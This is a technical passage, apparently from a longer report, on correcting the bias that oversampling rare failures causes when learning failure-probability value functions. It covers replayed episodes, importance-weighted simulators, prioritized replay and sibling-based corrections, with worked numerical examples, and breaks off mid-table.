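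where the minimum is over the next actions a′. The number of copies g depends on how often the recorded agent failed after reaching s′, while the minimum describes an agent that acts as safely as possible from there. The two no longer cancel.

Suppose a robot reaches a ramp in 10 percent of its runs and level ground in the rest. On level ground it fails with probability 0.001 whatever it does. On the ramp it fails with probability 0.01 if it brakes and 0.49 if it doesn't, and the recorded agent braked on half of its ramp runs. An agent that always brakes would fail with probability 0.0019.

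With k = 999, the recorded agent's many failures on the ramp raise the apparent share of ramps from 10 to 93 percent. Q-learning combines this share with the inflated values for the best actions and estimates a failure probability of 0.88 at the start of the run. Dividing the odds by 999 gives 0.0075, which is almost four times too high. The rescaled estimate can also be too low. If braking made the ramp perfectly safe, the correct probability would be 0.0009, but the estimate would be about 25 times lower, because the training data would consist mostly of ramps, where the best action never fails.

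With or without the minimum, this problem arises whenever the developer evaluates a policy other than the recorded one. It can even arise for the recorded policy if that policy is partly random and the algorithm, as some do, draws a fresh next action for each target instead of using the recorded one. Copying failures makes risky actions more common among the recorded actions but not among the fresh ones, so the rescaled estimate is too low.

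### Repeating single steps into failure compounds the error

A developer may store single transitions rather than whole episodes, and repeat only the transitions that end in failure. If the chance of failing on the next step is f, including each of these transitions k times multiplies the odds of that failure by k and raises its chance in the training data to f′. The target for each state then includes both its own inflated chance of immediate failure and the inflated value of the next state.

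Suppose a robot fails with probability 0.001 on each step and finishes safely if it gets through a fixed number of steps. With T steps left, the probability of eventual failure is 1 − 0.999^T, and the odds are (1/0.999)^T − 1. Oversampling failure steps by a factor of k = 50 raises the per-step failure probability in the training data, f′, to 0.0477, so the learned odds are (1/0.9523)^T − 1.

| Steps left | Actual probability | Learned probability | Odds too high by a factor of | After dividing the odds by 50 |
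|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.048 | 50 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.39 | 63 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.992 | about 1,250 | 0.72 |

Dividing by 50 is exact with one step left and fairly accurate with ten, but with 100 steps left it gives a probability more than seven times too high. Dividing by 1,250 would correct the estimate with 100 steps left but make the estimate for the last step 25 times too low. As a rough guide, the compounding is mild while k × f × T is well below 1, that is, while even the inflated chance of failure over the remaining steps is small, but here the product is 5 for 100 steps.

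Copying whole episodes avoids the compounding because it also copies the safe steps before each failure. In the same chain, copying failed episodes 50 times raises the chance of failing on the next step 48-fold when one step is left, but only about 9-fold when 100 are left. This makes the odds of eventual failure exactly 50 times too high in both states.

Repeating single transitions can even reverse the ranking of states. Suppose another robot has one step left and a 0.5 chance of failing on it. The model learns odds of 50 to 1, or a probability of 0.980. The robot with 100 steps left gets 0.992, although its actual risk is only 0.095. Isotonic regression, and any other correction that preserves the order of the scores, cannot fix this. A more flexible function of the score cannot fix it either, because a robot with one step left and an actual risk of 0.72 would also get 0.992, and the function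 would have to give both robots the same corrected risk.

The developer therefore has to correct the individual steps before the errors combine. One way is to train a classifier for failure on the next step only, divide its odds by k, and use the corrected chance h(s) in the recursion

V(s) = h(s) + [1 − h(s)] × E[V(s′) | no failure on this step]

The average over the remaining next states needs no correction, because copying failures leaves the proportions among the other transitions unchanged. Another correction is to multiply each bootstrapped target by an importance weight. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulator with altered transition probabilities. Prioritized replay also favours individual transitions, so it has the same problem whenever the priority depends on the outcome.

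A neural network can add a further error, because similar states share features. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) studied this in the Atari game *Alien*. After a rewarded step, raising the value of one state can also raise the value of the similar state that follows it, which raises the next target. In an idealised case where training replays one transition repeatedly, the growth stops at a limit set by the size of the reward and the discount factor. This loop needs a target that includes the next state's value, so it cannot start at a failure that ends the run, where the target is exactly 1. It could start if the function counts safety violations and the run continues after each one.

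### Selecting by outcome is harmless when nothing is random

Copying failures changes the transition frequencies only if the same state and action can have different results. If each action in a state has a single possible result, copying its transition only gives that state and action more updates. A table of Q(s, a) should then be unbiased, provided that the next action in each target comes from the policy being evaluated.

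The clearest published evidence comes from hindsight experience replay (HER), a method for training agents to reach many goals. When an agent aims for one place and ends up in another, HER can store the attempt as if the second place had been the goal. This turns failed attempts into examples of success, but it also selects data by outcome.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a case in which hindsight experience replay (HER) overestimates the value of an action. They took a world with a finite number of states and added an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. With 100 states, the action reaches any given goal one time in 100. But whichever state the agent lands in, HER can record that state as the goal and the action as a success. They proved that whenever learning converges, the estimated value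 of this action is too high for every goal and every starting state in which the agent is not already frozen. In their experiment, the agent learned to choose the action every time.

They also proved that HER is unbiased in deterministic worlds where the agent can reach any goal from any state, which explains why it works well in many robotics simulators. *Goal-Conditioned Q-Learning as Knowledge Distillation* (2022) identifies the same condition for its own method, which is biased only if selecting transitions by their reward changes the distribution of next states. *USHER* (2022) derives importance weights that remove HER's bias in random worlds, and reports higher success rates in a range of them. Its theory does not cover the bias that may remain with finite data.

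Oversampling failures can bias a failure value function even when the simulator is deterministic, because the model's inputs may leave out something that affects the result, such as the wind. Stored experience from a physical robot will nearly always contain some randomness that the inputs don't account for.

### Carrying the class ratio through the recursion

Bootstrapping can also work with an artificial class ratio if the developer builds the ratio into the recursion. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) does this to predict which states an agent will reach.

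Their classifier receives a state s, an action a and a candidate state z. In half of the training examples, z is a state that the agent reached later in the same run, with nearer states more likely to appear. In the other half, z is a random state from the data. If p₊(z|s, a) is the discounted probability of reaching z and p(z) is the overall frequency of z, the best possible classifier has odds of

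C / (1 − C) = p₊(z|s, a) / p(z)

The negative examples matter here. They are random states of every kind, including ones that the agent will reach, and not just states that it won't. The odds are therefore proportional to the probability of reaching z. The ordinary odds of failure, V/(1 − V), are not proportional to V, so averaging them over the next states would give the wrong answer. The odds in C-learning can be averaged, and they satisfy

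odds(s, a, z) = (1 − γ) × P(z|s, a) / p(z) + γ × E[odds(s′, a′, z)]

To train the classifier from single transitions, the method applies three rules to each one:

1. The actual next state counts as a positive example with weight 1 − γ.
2. A random state z counts as a negative example with weight 1.
3. The same z also counts as a positive example with weight γw, where w is the classifier's current odds for z at the next state and action.

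The last rule is the bootstrapping step. Ordinary bootstrapping, with the classifier's probability as the next target, would give a different answer. If there is no discount and the agent is equally likely to move to a state with odds of 3 or one with odds of 0, the correct odds are 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6. Averaging the probabilities of the two states, 0.75 and 0, gives 0.375, which corresponds to odds of only 0.6.

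Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to the best possible classifier in the tabular case. They also tested it in a small continuous environment where they could measure the prediction error. With data from the policy they were evaluating, Q-learning with relabelled goals had more than three times the error of C-learning. With data from another policy, C-learning's error was 14 percent lower than Q-learning's. Q-learning was very sensitive to the share of random goals in its training data, and some shares made its predictions worse than assuming that every state was equally likely. The best share was close to (1 + γ)/2, the value they had derived by matching Q-learning's loss to C-learning's.

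A follow-up, *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021), comes closer to a failure value function. It trains a classifier to predict whether an agent will ever solve a task, using example states in which the task has been solved. The paper defines class weights that make the classifier's odds equal to the discounted probability of success, but its training loss omits the overall frequency of success, so the learned odds are only proportional to that probability. Proportional odds are enough to choose between actions, but a developer who needs a failure probability has to restore the missing constant.

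The same idea can be adapted to failures without discounting. Write O(s) for the classifier's odds, and let every transition from s count once as a negative example. If the next state is a failure, the transition also counts m times as a positive example. If the run continues to s′, it counts O(s′) times as a positive example, and if the run ends safely, it adds no positive weight. The odds settle at the average positive weight per negative example, so

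O(s) = E[O(s′)], with O = m at a failure and 0 at a safe end

This is the original recursion for V multiplied by m, so O(s) = mV(s) in every state. In the chain with 100 steps left and m = 50, the odds are 4.76, and dividing them by 50 gives the correct 0.095. Repeating the transitions without this change gave odds of 131.

The developer can also sample failing transitions, used only as positive examples, separately from ordinary transitions. If each batch contains equal numbers of the two, m is 1/φ, where φ is the share of transitions in use that end in failure. She has to know φ to recover V, and the stored failures must resemble those in use. But an error in φ does not compound with the number of steps remaining. If her estimate of φ is twice the true value, every failure probability will also be twice its true value.

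The drawback is noise, because a transition to a state in which failure is nearly certain has a weight close to m. With m in the hundreds, a few such transitions can dominate a batch. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues warn of high variance when the policy's future differs greatly from the stored data. On two robot manipulation tasks, they got better results by mixing the bootstrapped loss with one based on states the agent had reached. Their experiments measured how well agents predicted and reached goals. Those goals are much more common than the failures of a well-trained robot, so it is still unclear how accurate this approach is for rare failures.

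## Can learning be corrected when a simulator produces failures too often?

Learning can be corrected if the developer knows how often the failures should have happened. In a simulator she sets the chance of a gust of wind or a broken motor, so she knows how far she has raised it at every step. She can weight each training target to cancel the increase before updating the value function, which stops the error from compounding over the remaining steps. The weights add noise, however, and a badly chosen failure rate can make learning noisier than it would be without oversampling.

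### How the weights work

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, assume that a rare event, such as a gust, strikes in state s with a small known probability ε(s), whatever the agent does. The simulator raises this probability to ε̂(s) and leaves everything else unchanged. The developer doesn't need to know how the agent normally moves or what happens after an event. One step of training works as follows:

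1. The agent chooses an action in state s.
2. The simulator triggers the event with probability ε̂(s), then produces a reward r and a next state s′.
3. The weight w is ε(s)/ε̂(s) if the event happened, and (1 − ε(s))/(1 − ε̂(s)) if it didn't.
4. The estimate V(s) moves slightly towards the weighted target, w × [r + γV(s′)].

Let A be the average of r + γV(s′) after an event, and B the average without one. The average weighted target is then

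ε̂ × (ε/ε̂) × A + (1 − ε̂) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂)] × B = εA + (1 − ε)B

The simulated rate ε̂ cancels, and the right-hand side is the average target at the natural rate. A table with one value per state therefore settles at the correct values for any ε̂ between 0 and 1.

For a failure value function without discounting, the target before weighting is 1 after a failure and V(s′) otherwise. The earlier robot fails with probability 0.001 on each step. If gusts cause its failures and the simulator produces gusts on 10 percent of steps, the weights are 0.01 after a gust and 1.11 otherwise. The correct value with 99 steps left is 0.0943, so the average weighted target with 100 steps left is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.11 × 0.0943 = 0.0952, which is the correct value.

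In this example the developer could avoid simulating gusts. She knows ε and that a gust always ends in failure, so she can use ε + (1 − ε)V(s′) as the target. Simulated gusts are useful when their consequences are uncertain, for example if a gust topples the robot only on some slopes. If the simulator can save and reload a state, she can also simulate one step from that state with a gust and one without, then average the two targets in the proportions ε and 1 − ε. This needs no weights but takes two simulated steps per update.

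### How often should the simulator cause a failure?

Frank and colleagues set the simulated rate to the share of V(s) that comes from the event. When all values are positive, this is

ε*(s) = ε(s) × A / V(s)

At this rate, the weighted target averages V(s) both after an event and without one. If A and B never varied, every target would equal V(s) exactly, with no noise. They usually do vary, and the developer cannot remove the noise this causes by changing ε̂ alone.

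For the robot, A is 1, so the rule gives 0.001/0.0952 = 0.0105 with 100 steps left, 0.10 with ten steps left and 1 with one step left. Each value is the probability that the robot fails on its next step, given that it fails within the steps left. The simulated runs therefore resemble the real robot's failed runs, as in the Doob transform.

The developer doesn't know V(s) at the start, so the algorithm of Frank and colleagues estimates the share during training. It starts with ε̂ = 0.5 in every state and keeps two running averages for each state. T(s) is the average of ε × [r + γV(s′)] after events, and U(s) is the average of (1 − ε) × [r + γV(s′)] after ordinary steps. The algorithm then sets ε̂ to |T| / (|T| + |U|), but keeps it between a small number δ and 1 − δ so that both outcomes keep occurring. Frank and colleagues proved that values stored in a table converge to the correct ones under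 standard conditions.

### Weighting the target or the whole error

Frank and colleagues' algorithm weights only the target, so each update is proportional to w × target − V(s). Many other algorithms weight the whole error, w × [target − V(s)]. Because the weight averages 1 and V(s) is fixed during the update, both versions have the same average update and settle at the same value, but they differ in how noisy their updates are.

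The table shows the standard deviation of a single update (before multiplying by the learning rate) for the robot with 100 steps left, once the estimates are correct.

| Simulated chance of a gust | Weighting the target | Weighting the whole error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (natural rate) | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.0105 (share of the value) | 0 | 0.0089 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0030 |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.0018 |

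Weighting the target works better than weighting the whole error at the rate that Frank and colleagues recommend. But at a rate of 0.1 it is about as noisy as no oversampling, and at 0.5, where their algorithm starts, it is three times noisier. Weighting the whole error does better at both rates because on an ordinary step the target is close to V(s), so the error is close to zero and weighting it changes little. A developer who picks a simulated failure rate by hand should therefore weight the whole error.

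Weighting the target can also produce probabilities above 1. If the simulated rate is 0.5 and the next state has a value of 0.9, the weighted target is 1.8.

In *Importance Sampling Placement in Off-Policy Temporal-Difference Algorithms* (2022), Graves and Ghiassian compared weighting the whole error with weighting only the target in ten algorithms. In their task, an agent moves along eight states towards a crash. The recorded agent turns away half the time in each of the last four states, and the algorithms have to evaluate an agent that never turns away. Weighting the whole error worked better in almost all cases and tolerated a wider range of learning rates. In an earlier comparison, *Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018), three algorithms did marginally better when only the target was weighted, but they converged over a much narrower range of learning rates.

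These experiments correct for a difference in actions, not for extra failures in a simulator. In the last four states, the weight is 2 when the recorded agent moves forward and 0 when it turns away. When the weight is 0, weighting the target pulls the estimate towards zero, whereas weighting the whole error leaves the estimate unchanged. The results are therefore not evidence against weighting the target when the simulator uses the rate that Frank and colleagues recommend.

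### Random chains and a telecommunications network

Frank and colleagues first tested their method on randomly generated chains of ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the chain entered with probability 0.001 per step. Entering the rare state gave an average reward of 10,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary step. For every transition their own method used, they gave ordinary temporal-difference learning 2,300 transitions, so that each set had a 90 percent chance of including at least one rare event.

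Their method was still more accurate, averaged over 70 runs. It performed almost as well as an earlier algorithm that can be used only when every transition probability is known and can be controlled. The task strongly favours oversampling because, on average, the rare event contributes about ten times as much reward per step as everything else.

The second test used an agent that builds and maintains a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. Its policy connects the cities with nine links and no spare routes, so any broken link cuts some of them off. Each link fails about once in 1,460 days. The algorithm settled on simulating a failure on 15.5 percent of days, equivalent to each link failing every 54 days. Its estimates converged quickly, whereas those from ordinary temporal-difference learning fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value. Speed matters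 because each training episode simulates ten years, with a routing calculation for every day.

The paper gives the natural chance of a failure as 0.00896 per day, but nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days give about 0.0061. If the simulator's natural rate had been 0.0061, weights based on 0.00896 would have overstated the contribution of failures by about 46 percent. The two methods' results eventually agreed, so both probably used the same rate.

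The network has too many states for a table, so Frank and colleagues estimated the value of each state from 270 yes-or-no features. With this kind of estimate, weighting each target is not enough, because extra failures also change which states the agent visits. The general version of their algorithm therefore multiplies all the weights since the start of the run. They argue that the developer can leave out this noisy product if failure states and ordinary states share no features. But extra failures can change how often each ordinary state occurs, for example by ending runs early, and the remaining weights don't correct for that.

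### Learning where to put backups

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the same weights in Q-learning. Weighting each simulated step restores the natural transition frequencies in every target, which avoids the bias that copying failed episodes causes in Q-learning. According to *Importance Sampling based Exploration in Q Learning* (2021), one-step Q-learning needs weights when the developer oversamples the outside events that determine the next state, but not when she tries some actions more often than others.

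The application is edge computing, in which programs for phones or cars run on servers close to the user. At each step, the operator chooses which server runs a user's program, and whether and where to keep a backup. The server fails with a natural probability of 0.01. In a test with nine servers, a failure without a usable backup carried a penalty of 15,000. For one state, the learned values were −15.1 with a backup on a different server, −75.2 with no backup and −81.2 with a backup on the same server, where it would be useless.

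The method ranks these choices sensibly, but the values look wrong. Without a backup, the risk of failure on the next step alone should cost 0.01 × 15,000 = 150 on average, and any other costs add to that. The learned cost is only about half of 150. Heavy discounting or incomplete training could explain the difference.

Siew and colleagues compared their method with three versions of Q-learning that didn't oversample failures. The first trained with failures at their natural rate and could use backups. The second trained with failures but couldn't use backups, and the third trained without either. When they tested the resulting policies at the natural failure rate, their method had the lowest average cost, although its backup costs were higher. Only the comparison with the first version isolates the effect of oversampling.

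Siew and colleagues report that the baselines learned only a uniform or random policy. This is surprising because failures on 1 percent of steps are not very rare, but the learning rate may explain it. In the test with three servers, a failure cost 4,000, so failures cost an average of 40 per step. Their method used a constant learning rate of 0.05. At that rate, with natural sampling, the random variation in failures alone would make the estimate fluctuate by about 64. If half the simulated steps were failures, correctly weighted, it would fluctuate by about 6. A smaller learning rate would also reduce the noise, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary Q-learning could never find a good policy.

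They also prove that the estimates stay bounded and converge to the best policy, but the proof of boundedness contains a mistake. The proof splits each update into an average part and a random part that should average zero. The random part doesn't average zero, because the average part uses the simulator's inflated transition probabilities, p̂, while the weighted target averages to the value under the natural probabilities, p. Replacing p̂ with p in the average part fixes the proof. The proof of convergence already uses the correct relation, p̂ × w = p.

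A second gap, which is harder to close, is in the proof for a version of the method that uses eligibility traces. These traces pass each error back to earlier states and multiply the weights along the way. The proof treats the product as bounded because each weight is bounded, but a product can grow with the number of steps. If the simulator raises the failure rate from 0.01 to 0.5, each ordinary step has a weight of 1.98. With a discount factor of 0.9, 20 such steps in a row multiply an error by about 100,000.

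### When the weights are wrong or too large

If the developer uses the wrong ε, the method learns values that would be correct if failures occurred at that rate. For the robot with 100 steps left, assuming a gust rate of 0.002 instead of 0.001 gives a failure probability of 0.181 instead of 0.095. If one event is enough to cause a failure, the error in the estimated probability is roughly proportional to the error in ε. If a failure requires two independent events, doubling both assumed rates makes the estimated probability about four times as high.

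Frank and colleagues suggest that developers could learn ε from data but expect this to be difficult. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) points out more broadly that developers don't know exactly how often each state occurs in the real world or in the simulator. As with any forced fault, the weights also cannot correct failures that the simulator models unrealistically.

The assumption that failures don't depend on the agent's action is easier to relax. If slippery steps are more likely when the robot hurries, the developer can use ε(s, a) in place of ε(s), and the derivation still works. But the simulator must be able to trigger the event separately, and the developer must record each time it does. Many robots fall because an ordinary movement goes slightly wrong, and a simulator has no single setting that controls this.

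Estimates based on complete runs can also depend heavily on rare runs with very large weights, because each run's weight is the product of its step weights. If the simulator raises the chance of a gust at each step from 0.001 to 0.1, only about one 100-step run in 38,000 has no gust, and that run has a weight of about 34,000. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses products of step weights to evaluate a four-legged Go2 robot that naturally fails about once in 2,800 runs. Bootstrapping from one step at a time avoids the product when the values are stored in a table.

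For complete runs, the developer can limit the weights with a defensive mixture, simulating some runs at natural rates and calculating every weight relative to the whole mixture. If a tenth of the runs are natural, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a defensive mixture for the situations in which runs begin. The developer can also weight states by how often they occur instead of weighting whole runs. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) notes that this can greatly reduce the noise.

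### Bootstrapping can handle some rare failures without oversampling them

Suppose a robot falls only after losing its balance in six stages. At each stage, it has a 0.1 chance of getting worse and otherwise recovers and finishes safely. From the first stage, the probability of falling is one in a million. Estimating this probability from complete runs with a relative standard error of 10 percent would take about 100 million runs. A developer could get the same precision by estimating the six transition probabilities separately and multiplying them, which takes about 5,400 simulated steps from each stage, or 32,400 in total.

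Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, studied least-squares temporal-difference learning, which counts the observed transitions from each state and then solves the equations for V using those frequencies. They proved that, under their assumptions, the data needed for a given relative accuracy grow at most in proportion to n³, where n is the number of states. With complete runs, the requirement can grow exponentially with n. In their simulations of chains with 20, 40 and 80 states, the error of the least-squares method grew more slowly than n³.

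The result requires starting points spread fairly evenly over the states. When Cheng and Weare instead drew starting points from the chain's long-run distribution, in which some intermediate states are extremely rare, the error grew exponentially. With 80 states, the method usually produced no estimate. Their approach therefore oversamples rare states but not failures. This causes no bias when the estimates are stored in a table.

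The other main condition is that the agent can reach failure through a series of steps that are each reasonably likely. A gust that knocks the robot over in one step doesn't meet this condition. Unless the developer already knows how often gusts occur, she still has to observe enough of them at their natural rate to estimate that rate. Bootstrapping from varied starting points therefore suits failures that develop gradually. Raising the event rate in a simulator is a better fit for sudden failures whose natural rate is known.

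The theorem covers tables and an exact solution of the equations, not neural networks or the usual step-by-step updates. Cheng and Weare note that those updates converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to happen. The review *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) describes related methods in chemistry, where researchers estimate the probability that a molecule reaches one state before another. Over two decades, these methods have progressed from uncertain estimates for tens of states to precise ones for millions. According to the review, sampling chosen for statistical efficiency could make the calculation unstable, so researchers should also check for this.

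### Learning which disturbances to simulate

Frank and colleagues control a single probability, but failures often result from a sequence of small disturbances. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained networks to choose disturbances that lead to failure in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. They then weighted each run by its natural probability divided by its probability under the networks. If each disturbance fully determines the next state, the ideal probability of choosing a disturbance is its natural probability times the failure probability after it, divided by the failure probability before it. This extends Frank and colleagues' rule from one event to every possible disturbance.

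The approach was tested on a controller that balances a pendulum while random pushes disturb it over 20 steps. The controller failed in about 2 runs per 100,000. Each method was limited to 50,000 runs, which would naturally contain about one failure. The table shows each method's average error over ten trials, as a percentage of the true failure rate. Each learned method's result uses the number of networks that worked best for it.

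| Method | Pushes of a few fixed sizes | Pushes of any size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 99% | 103% |
| Networks trained on complete runs | 11% | 10% |
| Networks trained with a bootstrapped value function | 35% | 30% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or the right. With pushes of any size, a single network trained on complete runs tended to find falls in only one direction and underestimated the failure rate by 51 percent on average. Adding a second network reduced the average error to 10 percent. Weights cannot make up for a kind of failure that the simulator never produces, because they only correct the frequency of the failures it does produce. Both learned methods also failed in early tests with high-dimensional disturbances.

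More recent research uses similar ideas for physical systems and language models. In *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, Du and He (2026) train an estimate of the probability of a rare physical event and use it to steer simulations towards that event. Their method can reuse stored simulations, and they report more accurate estimates than existing methods give.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a language model's parameters to make a rare behaviour more common, then weight the results to estimate how often it occurs in the original model. For events with probabilities below one in ten million, they report an average efficiency gain of more than 800-fold over ordinary sampling in the settings that were easiest to check. They estimate overall failure rates but don't train a value function.

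*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also alters a language model to make failures more common, but uses the weighted estimate only to check its main one. A few failures can carry most of the weight, and the altered model may rarely produce some failures that the original model would produce. The main estimate extrapolates from the altered model's failure rate, assuming that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly as the alteration becomes weaker.

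## Can learning be corrected when stored failures are replayed too often?

When a developer oversamples failures from a replay buffer, the algorithm calculates the probability of drawing each stored transition. It can use these probabilities to give every transition the right weight, so the developer doesn't have to work out how much she has raised the failure rate. But the standard method, prioritized replay, usually applies the full weights only at the end of training. Until then, a failure that happens once in 1,000 tries can look about six times as likely as it is.

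### How prioritized replay works

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed replaying surprising transitions more often than predictable ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Give each transition i a priority pᵢ equal to |δᵢ| plus a small constant. Here δᵢ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the model's estimate and its bootstrapped target when the algorithm last replayed the transition. New transitions get the highest priority so far.
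2. Draw transition i with probability P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pⱼ^α, where the sum runs over the whole buffer. If α is 0, all transitions are equally likely.
3. Multiply the error by the weight wᵢ = [1 / (N × P(i))]^β, where N is the number of stored transitions.
4. Divide all the weights by the largest one, so that weighting never enlarges an update.

When β is 1, the weights cancel the uneven sampling and restore the frequencies in the buffer, but they cannot help if the buffer itself contains too many failures. Schaul and colleagues set α to 0.6 and raised β linearly from 0.4 to 1 during training. They acknowledge that prioritized replay changes the values to which the estimates converge, but guess that a small bias doesn't matter early on, when the policy and the targets are still changing.

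The method improved the scores of DQN, an agent that learns action values with a neural network, in 41 of 49 Atari games and raised the median score from 48 to 106 percent of human level. However, these results provide little evidence about the bias. Schaul and colleagues describe their environments as nearly deterministic, and selecting by outcome does little harm in such environments. They also warn that when rewards are noisy, errors are a poor measure of what an agent can still learn.

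### What partial correction costs

Suppose the buffer contains 1,000 outcomes of the same state and action. One is a failure, with a target of 1, and the other 999 are safe endings, with a target of 0. The correct estimate is 0.001, which gives the failure an error of 0.999 and each safe ending an error of 0.001. With α = 0.6, the algorithm draws the failure 63 times as often as each safe ending, so the failure makes up about 6 percent of the draws.

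Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved a result that shows where the estimate will settle. If the loss is proportional to |δ|^τ, prioritized replay has the same average gradient, up to a constant factor, as uniform replay with a loss proportional to |δ|^m, where

m = τ + α − αβ

The sampling adds α to the exponent and the weights subtract αβ. For the usual squared loss τ is 2, so the estimate q minimises

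(1 − q)^m + 999 × q^m

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = (1/999)^(1/(m − 1))

Only an exponent of m = 2 gives the correct odds of 1 to 999. A larger exponent gives large errors more influence, which pulls the estimate towards the rare failure.

The table also shows the formula's results for the robot from earlier sections, which fails with probability 0.001 on each step. With 100 steps left, its actual probability of failing is 0.095.

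| β | Exponent m | Estimate with one step left | Estimate with 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.013 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 2.36 | 0.006 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 2.18 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

The error compounds, as it does when a developer repeats single steps that lead to failure. Under Schaul and colleagues' schedule, β is only 0.7 halfway through training, so the estimates are still far too high.

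An odds factor k can't describe this error, even for a single step, because prioritized replay divides the log-odds by m − 1, which pulls every probability towards 0.5. With β = 0, a failure probability of 0.9 is understated as 0.80. The developer could correct a one-step estimate by multiplying its log-odds by m − 1, but with 100 steps left this would change the estimate from 0.73 to 0.84, further from the correct value of 0.095. Replacing the squared loss with log loss doesn't help either, because the gradient of log loss with respect to the log-odds is also the error, q minus the target.

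The obvious remedy is to set β to 1 from the start. Schaul and colleagues tried this on a few Atari games and found that early learning was slower than with no weights, but the agent was less likely to settle on a poor policy too soon, and final results were sometimes better.

The fourth step, dividing by the largest weight, can undo part of the correction. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) point out in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* that dividing by the largest weight in each batch changes the average update. In a batch of one, every weight becomes 1, so the estimate in the example would settle at 0.013 even with β = 1. Larger batches keep most of the differences between weights, but the correction is still inexact. Dividing every weight by the same constant across all batches would be harmless.

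Schaul and colleagues also note that the divisor grows as β approaches 1, which makes the updates smaller. The updates are therefore smallest just when the weights become accurate. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities should keep training for a while after β reaches 1, and divide the weights by a fixed number.

### Changing the loss instead of the weights

Fujimoto and colleagues removed the weights and changed the loss. Their method, LAP, uses the squared error when the error is below 1 and the absolute error when it is larger. It also sets a minimum priority of 1, so all transitions with small errors are equally likely to be sampled. This keeps the exponent m at or below 2, which prevents large errors from having too much influence.

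LAP samples transitions uniformly when it trains a failure value function. It gives the same priority to every transition whose error is at most 1, and no error can exceed 1 because probabilities and their targets lie between 0 and 1. The estimates are therefore unbiased, but LAP doesn't replay failures more often than other transitions.

If the developer codes a failure as a cost of 100, LAP does prioritize failures, but it underestimates the expected cost. Large errors now enter the loss with an exponent of 1 + α, or 1.6. With one failure in 1,000 outcomes, the estimated cost settles at about 0.016 instead of 0.1. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof show a similar problem without prioritization. When a reward of 100 occurs 1 percent of the time, the same mixture of squared and absolute error gives an estimate of 0.01, although the average reward is 1.

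An agent can still perform better with such a loss, because the loss is less sensitive to noise. On a simulated humanoid, Fujimoto and colleagues' base algorithm scored 6,438 with uniform replay, 5,629 with prioritized replay and 7,856 with LAP, averaged over ten runs. A version that kept uniform replay and changed only the loss scored 8,266. The improvement in that task therefore came from the loss, not from replaying some transitions more often. These scores don't measure how accurate the estimates are.

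### Keeping the choice of situation but not of outcome

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof separate the useful part of prioritized replay from the harmful part. They group all stored transitions that have the same state and action, and call the members of a group siblings. Let uᵢ = pᵢ^α, let s be the sum of these values over a group, and let S be the sum over the whole buffer. Prioritized replay draws from the group with probability s/S, and picks sibling i within it with probability uᵢ/s.

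The first probability directs training towards state-action pairs with large errors. The second causes the bias by favouring surprising outcomes of the same action. Partial weights reduce the influence of sibling i from uᵢ to uᵢ^(1−β), but the siblings count equally only when β is 1.

All three of their corrections use the priorities to choose a group and then ignore them within it:

- **SAMPLE** draws one sibling at random, with equal probabilities, and trains on it.
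- **AVG** trains on the average target of all the siblings, or of a random subset.
- **MODEL** counts how often each outcome occurred in the group and draws an outcome in proportion to its count.

The importance weight of a transition also changes. If the group has n members, SAMPLE draws each of them with probability s/(S × n), so the weight is [n × S / (N × s)]^β. All siblings have the same weight, so in the example with one failure in 1,000 outcomes, the estimate settles at 0.001 for every value of β.

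SAMPLE trains on the failure only once in every 1,000 draws from the group, so it loses the frequent replay of failures that the developer may have wanted. AVG over the whole group includes the failure in every update, weighted by its correct frequency. For fixed targets, AVG's updates are never noisier than SAMPLE's, but averaging over more siblings did not consistently improve learning in the experiments.

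### Rare gains: a bandit and two chains

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof first tested their corrections on two problems with rare gains. In the bandit problem, a safe action always pays 2, and a risky one pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The risky action pays only 1 on average, but prioritized replay makes the rare payment look more common than it is. With α = 0.6 and β rising from 0.4, all methods eventually learned to choose the safe action, but over the whole of training prioritized replay averaged a return of 1.59, compared with 1.97 for uniform replay and each of the three corrections.

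They then trained prioritized replay and SAMPLE with 16 combinations of α and fixed β, using ten random seeds each. The formula for the loss exponent predicts which settings will make the agent choose the wrong action, which should happen whenever the estimated value of the risky action exceeds 2.

| α | β | Risky action's value by the formula | Average return, prioritized replay | Average return, SAMPLE |
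|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
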